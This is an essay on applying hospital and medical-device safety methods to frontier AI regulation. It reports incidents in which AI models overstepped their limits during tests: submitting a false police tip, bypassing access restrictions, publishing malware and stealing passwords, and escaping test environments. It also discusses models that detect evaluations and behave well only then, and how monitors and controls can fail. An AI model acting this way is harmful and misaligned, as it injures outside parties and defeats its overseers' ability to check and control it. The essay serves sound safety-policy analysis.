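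### Two safety cases instead of one

England's pair of safety cases is useful because it lets the hospital see the manufacturer's assumptions, check whether they are true locally, and deal with the risks that only the hospital can control.

A frontier developer's system card or risk report covers only the manufacturer's half of this work. A company that builds a product on the model usually does not write a matching safety case, even if it lets the model take actions with serious consequences. The developer cannot write that safety case alone because it does not know how each customer uses the model.

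Suppose a developer's tests show that its model obeys malicious instructions hidden in an email 0.5% of the time. A bank that lets the model issue refunds and receives 2,000 such emails a year should expect about ten wrongful refunds a year. A library that uses the same model to recommend books and receives 20 such emails a year should expect one failure every ten years, and the worst result is an odd recommendation. The bank needs a further control, such as an employee who approves large refunds, but the library probably doesn't need one.

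To adopt the practice, the developer would have to publish the conditions on which its own safety case depends and give customers enough test data to assess their own use. Customers would write a second safety case only for uses that could do serious harm, because requiring one from every shop with a chatbot would be unreasonable. The developer could require one by contract from, for example, any customer whose agents move money or control machinery without a person's approval.

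The developer should also write both safety cases for its own staff's use of the model, because it is then the deployer and has no customer to write the second. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", running without the company's knowledge or control, but could not have made these deployments hard to shut down.

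### A hazard log that stays open

System cards and risk reports describe a model or a company at one date. With a hazard log, an assessor could also see whether the company knew about a hazard before an incident, what it did about it and whether that worked.

A recent incident at Anthropic shows what such an entry could contain. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a police tip form for a real unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description.

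According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Participants in a hazard workshop might have found this gap by asking what would happen if a form on one of the random pages went to a real person.

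The following log entry is an illustration, not Anthropic's own assessment. It uses the English risk matrix and gives likelihood over one year of testing.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | During an automated test, the model sends false information to a real organisation through a web form |
| Causes | The test uses live websites; the instructions do not forbid form submissions; the model invents details to complete its task |
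| Effect | Police act on a false tip and question an innocent person |
| Existing controls | Written instructions to the model; the receiving organisation's own checks |
| Initial rating | Severity considerable, likelihood very high: 4 (unacceptable) |
| New controls | The test network blocks all outgoing submissions; an automatic scan looks for attempts every day |
| Evidence | Engineers attempt 1,000 submissions from each test environment and none gets out; the scan finds all 300 attempts that staff have planted |
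| Residual rating | Severity considerable, likelihood very low: 2 (tolerable if further reduction would cost more than it is worth) |
| Owner | The safety officer, who reopens the entry after an incident, a new tool or a change of test supplier |

In Philadelphia, a police spam filter was the control that worked, but Anthropic did not run it and could not have counted on it. The network block is stronger than a better instruction because it works even if the model does not follow its instructions. The planted attempts measure how well the scan finds failures. If the scan finds all 300 planted attempts, then by the rule of three it probably misses fewer than about 1% of similar attempts.

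To adopt the practice, a developer would need its own severity scale, because the English one describes harm to patients. It would also need to decide who can read the log. Publishing the full log could help attackers, but embedded assessors could read all of it and compare a sample of entries with the underlying records. They could then publish how many hazards were open, how long each had been open and how many had no tested control.

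### Rules for changes, agreed in advance

The FDA's predetermined change control plans are useful because the manufacturer commits to a pass mark before it has a new version to sell. Once a company has spent months on a model, everyone involved has a reason to accept a borderline result.

The nearest equivalent at frontier developers is the threshold in a safety framework. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how a threshold can become a matter of interpretation. Much of the disagreement concerned whether AI had doubled the speed of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. The public version acknowledged a significant acceleration, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.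 METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

In fairness, Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But a reader of the public version could easily have concluded that the company was comfortably below the threshold. A better rule would have settled beforehand how to treat uncertainty, for example by counting the threshold as crossed when the top of the plausible range reaches two. An estimate of 1.97 with a hypothetical range of 1.6 to 2.3 would then trigger the extra precautions, without any argument about whether 1.97 is close enough to two.

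A plan for a frontier model could contain rules like these invented ones:

| Planned change | Rule agreed beforehand |
|---|---|
| Retrain the model to refuse more requests for help with hacking | Release it if it passes the same tests as the old version and is no more likely to obey hidden instructions |
| Give the model live internet access during tests | Reopen the hazard log; begin only after the safety officer signs |
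| Start a much larger training run | Stop at fixed points to test for dangerous abilities; continue only if the results are below the agreed limits |

Customers also need a rule for model updates. Researchers testing an AI scribe at the University of Wisconsin were not told when the supplier updated it. Developers often let business customers stay on a specific version of a model for a time, so a customer could run the new version alongside the old one before switching. A contract could guarantee a minimum period for this, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

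### Compulsory reports to one body

A regulator that receives every manufacturer's reports can find links between events that seem isolated to the people reporting them. Frontier developers mostly investigate their own incidents and choose what to publish.

The false murder tip shows how long this can take. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date Anthropic found the tip, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* gives the date the company told the police.

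| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its account | 83 |

The police called the delay "unacceptable". If the tip had reached a detective, the police could have spent almost 12 weeks on a false lead before anyone told them to stop. The model had left the name and contact fields blank, so they could not have called the informant back. Meanwhile, nobody at Anthropic knew that this test needed fixing.

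The tip was one of several incidents. Anthropic also found that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some cases involved US government agencies' websites. Anthropic describes the known impact as minimal, and has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it is sure that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

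More serious incidents took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the model did) found three of the cases. It missed the fourth, from January, which Anthropic found only in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

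Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Staff reading transcripts at random would have had to read more than half of them for a 95% chance of finding even one of the four cases. Developers therefore need automatic scans, and outside assessors can help by asking for records that the scans have missed.

All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner. If someone had noticed the January case immediately, Anthropic could have checked the partner's other tests and perhaps prevented any later case. If the partner also builds tests for other developers, a central body could have warned those developers too.

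American states have started to require incident reports from AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the main deadlines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours. SB 53 shortens its limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

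However, the false tip probably would not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The definition mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even if the tip did count, the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so it would not have applied during the first 72 days.

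A more useful reporting system would collect near misses as well as disasters, much as a good hospital wants to hear about a wrong dose that a nurse caught in time. It would also require developers to look for incidents, for example by setting a minimum standard for scanning transcripts. Otherwise the developer with the worst monitoring would report the fewest incidents. One federal body should receive the reports, because separate state offices might each see only part of a pattern.

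Developers may worry that reports will expose trade secrets or help attackers. The concern about attackers is reasonable, and Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations partly to protect their systems. The body could keep such details confidential and still warn other developers about the type of failure. As with medical devices, it should reserve its heaviest penalties for missing or late reports.

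### Should a regulator approve models before release?

All five practices could leave the final decision with the developer. Some people want a regulator to make it instead, as the FDA does for medical products. *Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023) is an early proposal of this kind, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. It would require developers to prove at "approval gates" that a model is safe before it can reach the market. The regulator would examine the evidence directly, industry fees would partly fund its work, and checks would continue after release.

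Requiring approval before release would shift the burden of proof from the government, which otherwise generally has to find a reason to stop a model, to the developer, which would have to provide enough evidence to release it. Gaps in that evidence would then delay the company instead of exposing the public to the risk.

Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and keep useful models from everyone else. An approval rule could partly address this with a revenue threshold like New York's, where safety duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a threshold would not help a large company that wants to publish a model for anyone to download and modify, because the company could not prove what every later user would do with it.

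*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) argues that approval works best when the regulator can define the product and knows roughly which harms to test for. Neither is straightforward for frontier AI, where many companies may contribute to the final system. The paper does not reject approval, but suggests that governments first learn from other kinds of regulation and from better tests. AI Now's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that the FDA also asks whether a product works, which is hard to answer for a model with no single purpose.

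Cotra (2026) shows in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are still no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised safety claims that others can easily verify. A regulator that had to approve models today would therefore rely heavily on judgement. Supporters of regulatory approval can fairly reply that developers rely on the same uncertain judgement when they release a model, and also profit from the release.

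If frontier developers had an equivalent of the FDA's 510(k) route, each model might need to be only about as safe as the last. That comparison would provide the least evidence about any new abilities, so a regulator should instead require direct evidence about them.

Approval would also have to come earlier than it does for a medical device. If a model could do serious harm while its developer is still using it internally, approval on the day of public release would be too late. The regulator could approve limited internal use first, then wider internal use, and finally public release, requiring evidence from each stage before approving the next. This resembles the staged authorisation that the British commission proposed for medical AI. Until better tests exist, the regulator could start with what it can check now, such as whether the hazard log is complete, whether monitoring finds planted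 failures, and whether the safety officer was free to refuse.

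## Where do hospital methods fail for frontier AI?

Hospital methods work best when a product has a stated purpose, staff know roughly how it can go wrong, failures are common enough to count, the product behaves the same way in tests as on the ward, and nobody is at risk before it goes on sale. Medical AI does not always meet these five conditions, and frontier models may meet none of them.

### A model with no single intended use

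Testers of chest X-ray software collect cases that match its intended use. The EU's AI Act similarly defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider has in mind, including the context and conditions of use (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). An accurate statement of a general-purpose model's purpose would include almost anything people do with text, images and computers.

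An overall error rate then means little, because it depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a model makes serious mistakes on 0.1% of cooking questions and 5% of questions about drug doses. If 1% of its questions are about doses and the rest are about cooking, its overall error rate is about 0.15%. If a hospital group signs up and the share of dose questions rises to 20%, the overall rate rises to about 1.1%, although the model has not changed.

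A developer can assess the worst a model could do, whoever uses it, without listing every use. Anthropic's test of whether a model could do its entry-level researchers' jobs is one example. The EU also imposes extra duties on providers of the most advanced models because those models might enable harms such as cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But these assessments only estimate an upper limit on harm, so a model that could not help anyone build a weapon could still get a drug dose wrong.

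The other reply is to assess each deployment, much as the FDA judges a finished device whatever foundation model it contains. This works when a bank uses a model to issue refunds, because the bank knows the model's task, but not when staff find uses that nobody planned, as they did at the US Department of Veterans Affairs when they wrote clinical notes with general chat tools. Medicine has a similar problem, since doctors may prescribe an authorised drug for a purpose the regulator never reviewed.

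Together, the two replies cover the worst harms and the most important deployments, but not moderate harms in unplanned uses. A developer can probably find those only by monitoring how people use the model.

### Hazards without a precedent

Staff in a hospital's hazard workshop can predict many problems because they have seen late results and mixed-up records before. Nobody has comparable experience to draw on when predicting what a new frontier model might do.

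A hacking test that went wrong shows the difficulty. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems. The company's setup instructions told employees to install software that did not exist. Claude wrote a malicious program with that name and published it on PyPI, a public software registry, believing that PyPI was part of the simulation. It needed an email address to open an account there, so it tried to get money for a phone number, then found an email provider that did not require a phone number.

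The program was online for about an hour, and 15 real computers downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new software to check it for malware. Claude had not known that this company existed, but it obtained the company's passwords and used them to get further into its systems. Security specialists know each of these techniques, but a workshop would have been unlikely to predict the whole sequence or the victim.

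The usual answer is threat modelling, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, describes as a structured way to map how risks could materialise. The team can start with the harm and work backwards through the steps that would have to happen first. For this incident, the result might look like this (the table is an illustration, not Anthropic's own analysis):

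| Step that has to happen | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| The model reaches the real internet | Engineers try every connection before the first test |
| It opens an account with an outside service | The network blocks outgoing forms |
| It publishes a file | A live monitor halts the test |
| Other organisations run the file | Only the registry and those organisations can prevent this |

Anthropic acknowledges that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Checking the connections works even if the team doesn't know why a model would publish a malicious file. Similarly, the hospital's five-day limit on unread X-rays works even if no one knows why an X-ray went unread.

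Threat modelling still depends on somebody imagining the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a failure to find risks does not mean they are low, particularly when the people looking have limited access or resources. Hospitals overlook hazards too, but a new kind of error there often harms one patient at a time, so staff can learn from the first case. The most serious frontier hazards might cause a catastrophe the first time they occur.

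### Three million trials

Suppose the public would tolerate one serious failure in a million uses. By the rule of three, a developer would need about three million independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher. If one trial failed, the developer would need about 4.7 million trials.

Running three million automated tests may be feasible. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in its first search for incidents and found six in which Claude broke into real systems. A later search found another case. Even if none of the 141,006 runs had gone wrong and all had been independent, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 47,000.

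Those six runs were not independent. Four came from one test, in which the made-up company shared its name with a real website, and all four attacked the same real organisation. Treating the six runs as separate failures would therefore count one mistake four times.

Successful runs can repeat each other in the same way. Suppose the three million trials consist of 3,000 scenarios, each run 1,000 times. If the model always handles a given scenario safely or always handles it badly, the repeats add no information, and the developer effectively has 3,000 trials, which show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the correlation between repeats is only 0.1, the three million runs give about as much information as 30,000 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 10,000.

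Trials also have to resemble real use. A hospital can test software on consecutive patients, who are a fair sample of the patients it will see next month. Frontier AI developers have to write test scenarios before they know what customers will do. Some users will search for failures, and an attacker who needs only one success can try thousands of wordings. Anthropic's runs were hacking tests without the safeguards that protect its released models, so their failure rate is a poor guide to how often the models would fail in ordinary use.

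Even a proven failure rate of one in a million could be far too high. At that rate, a model used 100 million times a day would fail about 100 times a day, which might be tolerable if the failures were wrong refunds but not if they were catastrophes. To expect no more than one catastrophe in a century at that level of use, the developer would need a rate below about 1 in 3.7 trillion uses, which nobody could establish by counting failures.

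A better approach is to break the disaster into parts and test each part. Suppose it requires the model to attempt something dangerous, the monitor to miss the attempt and the network block to fail:

| Part | Highest acceptable rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes a dangerous attempt | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| The monitor misses it | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| The network block fails | 1 in 10 | 30 |
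| All three, if independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,330 in total |

This saves a lot of testing, but only if the parts are independent. They may not be, because a model capable of a sophisticated attempt may also be good at hiding it. If the monitor missed half of the real attempts, the combined rate would be 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times worse. The first row may also be an underestimate, because a model might make dangerous attempts less often in tests than in use.

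### When the model recognises the test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models can often detect when they are being evaluated. X-ray software cannot do this. It analyses an image the same way whether it comes from a regulator's test set or from a patient.

A frontier model may therefore do well on a test because it is safe, or because it behaves safely when it detects that it is being tested. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model would behave dangerously in use. The developer's test catches 95% of dangerous models that do not detect the test, and it never fails a safe model.

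| | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous model recognises the test | 5% | 0.6% |
| 80% of dangerous models recognise it and behave well | 81% | 8.3% |

A pass is strong evidence of safety in the first row, but in the second it barely changes what the developer already believed. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because a model that recognised the first test would probably recognise the others.

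Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes it is in a simulation may take risks it would otherwise avoid, because it expects no real consequences. In the PyPI incident, Claude noted that publishing the program would be wrong if the internet was real. It then concluded that its environment was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. That conclusion was wrong, and acting on it harmed real companies.

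Some evidence from before release keeps its value. A failure shows that the model can do the dangerous thing, whatever it believed at the time. Engineers can also test a network block by trying to get through it themselves, and the result does not depend on the model's beliefs. A clean record in tests of how the model chooses to behave loses the most value.

Shadow mode is hospitals' best answer to the problem of a model recognising a test, because it uses live cases. Developers could similarly give a model real tasks from their own staff and hold every action until a person approves it, so that no artificial scenario would reveal the test. But staff tasks at an AI company are a poor sample of what the public will ask for, and a model may have few opportunities to do harm while people check everything. A limited release, like the staged authorisation proposed for medical AI, could supply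 better evidence.

### Harm before anything is on sale

A manufacturer can train and test X-ray software on stored images for years without affecting a patient, so device law can focus on the point of sale. Frontier models can cause harm while they are still being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models had escaped a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

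By 31 July, the European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Two days later, its AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

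Whether the law covers these events is disputed. According to the European Commission's summary, the Act does not cover research and development before release. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both sides, drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act clearly does not apply to testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting a product into service. An unnamed Commission official agrees that the Act does not cover testing, but says it becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. The Hugging Face breach affected customers in the EU.

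Before these incidents, Pistillo of Apollo Research distinguished several situations that people tend to conflate in the public argument. The table combines that analysis with the current dispute.

| What the developer does | Does the AI Act apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests a new model before any release or internal use | Probably not | The Act exempts research, testing and development at this stage |
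| Loses control of such a test, and a company in the EU suffers | Disputed | Scannell would still call it testing; the Commission points to the effect on the market |
| Lets staff in the EU use an unreleased model for ordinary work | Arguably yes | "Putting into service" includes a provider's own use |
| Builds and uses a model only for scientific research | Probably not | A separate and narrow exemption covers it |

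Scannell seems to have the better reading for a model that nobody has yet sold or put to use. The Commission's case is stronger for models that reach the market. Pistillo notes that their providers must assess and reduce the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The Commission could therefore argue that a company that sells a model in the EU is responsible for how it managed the earlier tests. A company could avoid that responsibility by keeping its most dangerous model for itself, which would create an incentive lawmakers did not want.

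Medicine also regulates devices before they are sold. In the United States, a company that wants to try an unauthorised device on patients needs approval from an ethics committee, and also from the FDA if the device poses a significant risk. These duties begin when the research exposes people to the device, even if the company never sells it. A similar rule for AI could require approved containment for any test in which a model with strong hacking skills might reach outside systems.

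California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, but a break-in at three companies would probably not count as catastrophic. A containment rule should also be light enough that it doesn't lead developers to test less. The regulator could inspect the barriers around a test and let the company decide what to ask the model.

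### What nuclear power and aviation do differently

Nuclear law deals with early harm much better than device law does, because it regulates a dangerous activity and not only the sale of a product. An operator needs permission to build a reactor and again before loading the fuel. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer needs a permit to fly a prototype, and the permit limits where it flies and who is on board. Both are precedents for approving frontier models in stages, which could begin with permission for a large training run.

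The main objection is that a licensing review would be too slow. A review that takes several years is tolerable for a reactor, whose design can stay much the same for decades, but AI developers release new models every few months. A workable licence would have to cover the company's controls and set a limit on how capable its models may be, with a new review only when a model exceeds that limit.

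Aviation and nuclear power also have long experience with failures too rare to measure directly. Aviation regulators want a failure that would destroy a large airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without such a failure to show this directly. Manufacturers instead combine the measured failure rates of parts with an analysis of how those parts work together. Nuclear engineers do much the same in probabilistic risk assessment, which researchers have begun to adapt to advanced AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

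If each of two backup generators fails to start once in 100 attempts, both should fail together once in 10,000, provided their failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, they were not, and a single tsunami disabled nearly all the plant's emergency generators. The example of the model, the monitor and the network block relies on the same assumption. A frontier model could cause several of its controls to fail together if it understood how they worked.

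Aviation standards generally do not assign a failure rate to flight software. They require stricter specification, review and testing for software whose faults would have more serious consequences, and engineers must trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. Nobody can trace requirements this way in a frontier model, because its behaviour comes from training and researchers still understand its inner workings poorly. Aviation methods are therefore much more useful for the ordinary software around a model, such as the network block, than for the model itself.

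Neither industry helps much with the other differences, because reactors and airliners have narrow purposes and do not recognise tests. The car industry has a closer example in Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers exposed the deception by measuring exhaust fumes on the road. An AI model may develop similar behaviour without anyone intending it, but the remedy in both cases is to measure what happens in ordinary use.

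### Defeated or only limited?

How well hospital methods work for frontier AI depends largely on how bad the failure would be. Hospital statistics work well for failures that are frequent and do limited harm. If the bank's refund agent obeys hidden instructions in 50 of 10,000 realistic test emails, the true rate is probably between 0.38% and 0.66%, which is precise enough for planning controls. The bank would still need to check real refunds, in case the agent behaves differently in use.

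Relying mainly on an accuracy test before sale, as hospitals do, doesn't work for catastrophic failures of frontier AI. No such test can cover every use or measure how often such rare failures occur, and the harm may happen before the test. Other hospital practices still work because they don't depend on such a test. A safety officer can refuse to sign off on a system even if no one can calculate its failure rate, and a hazard log is useful even when a hazard's likelihood is unknown.

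The English risk matrix also handles missing evidence better than it might seem, because it treats a catastrophic hazard as unacceptable unless its likelihood is very low. A hospital that could not justify a "very low" rating would not be allowed to switch the system on. Frontier developers set their own limits, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established way for anyone to check those decisions before a release.
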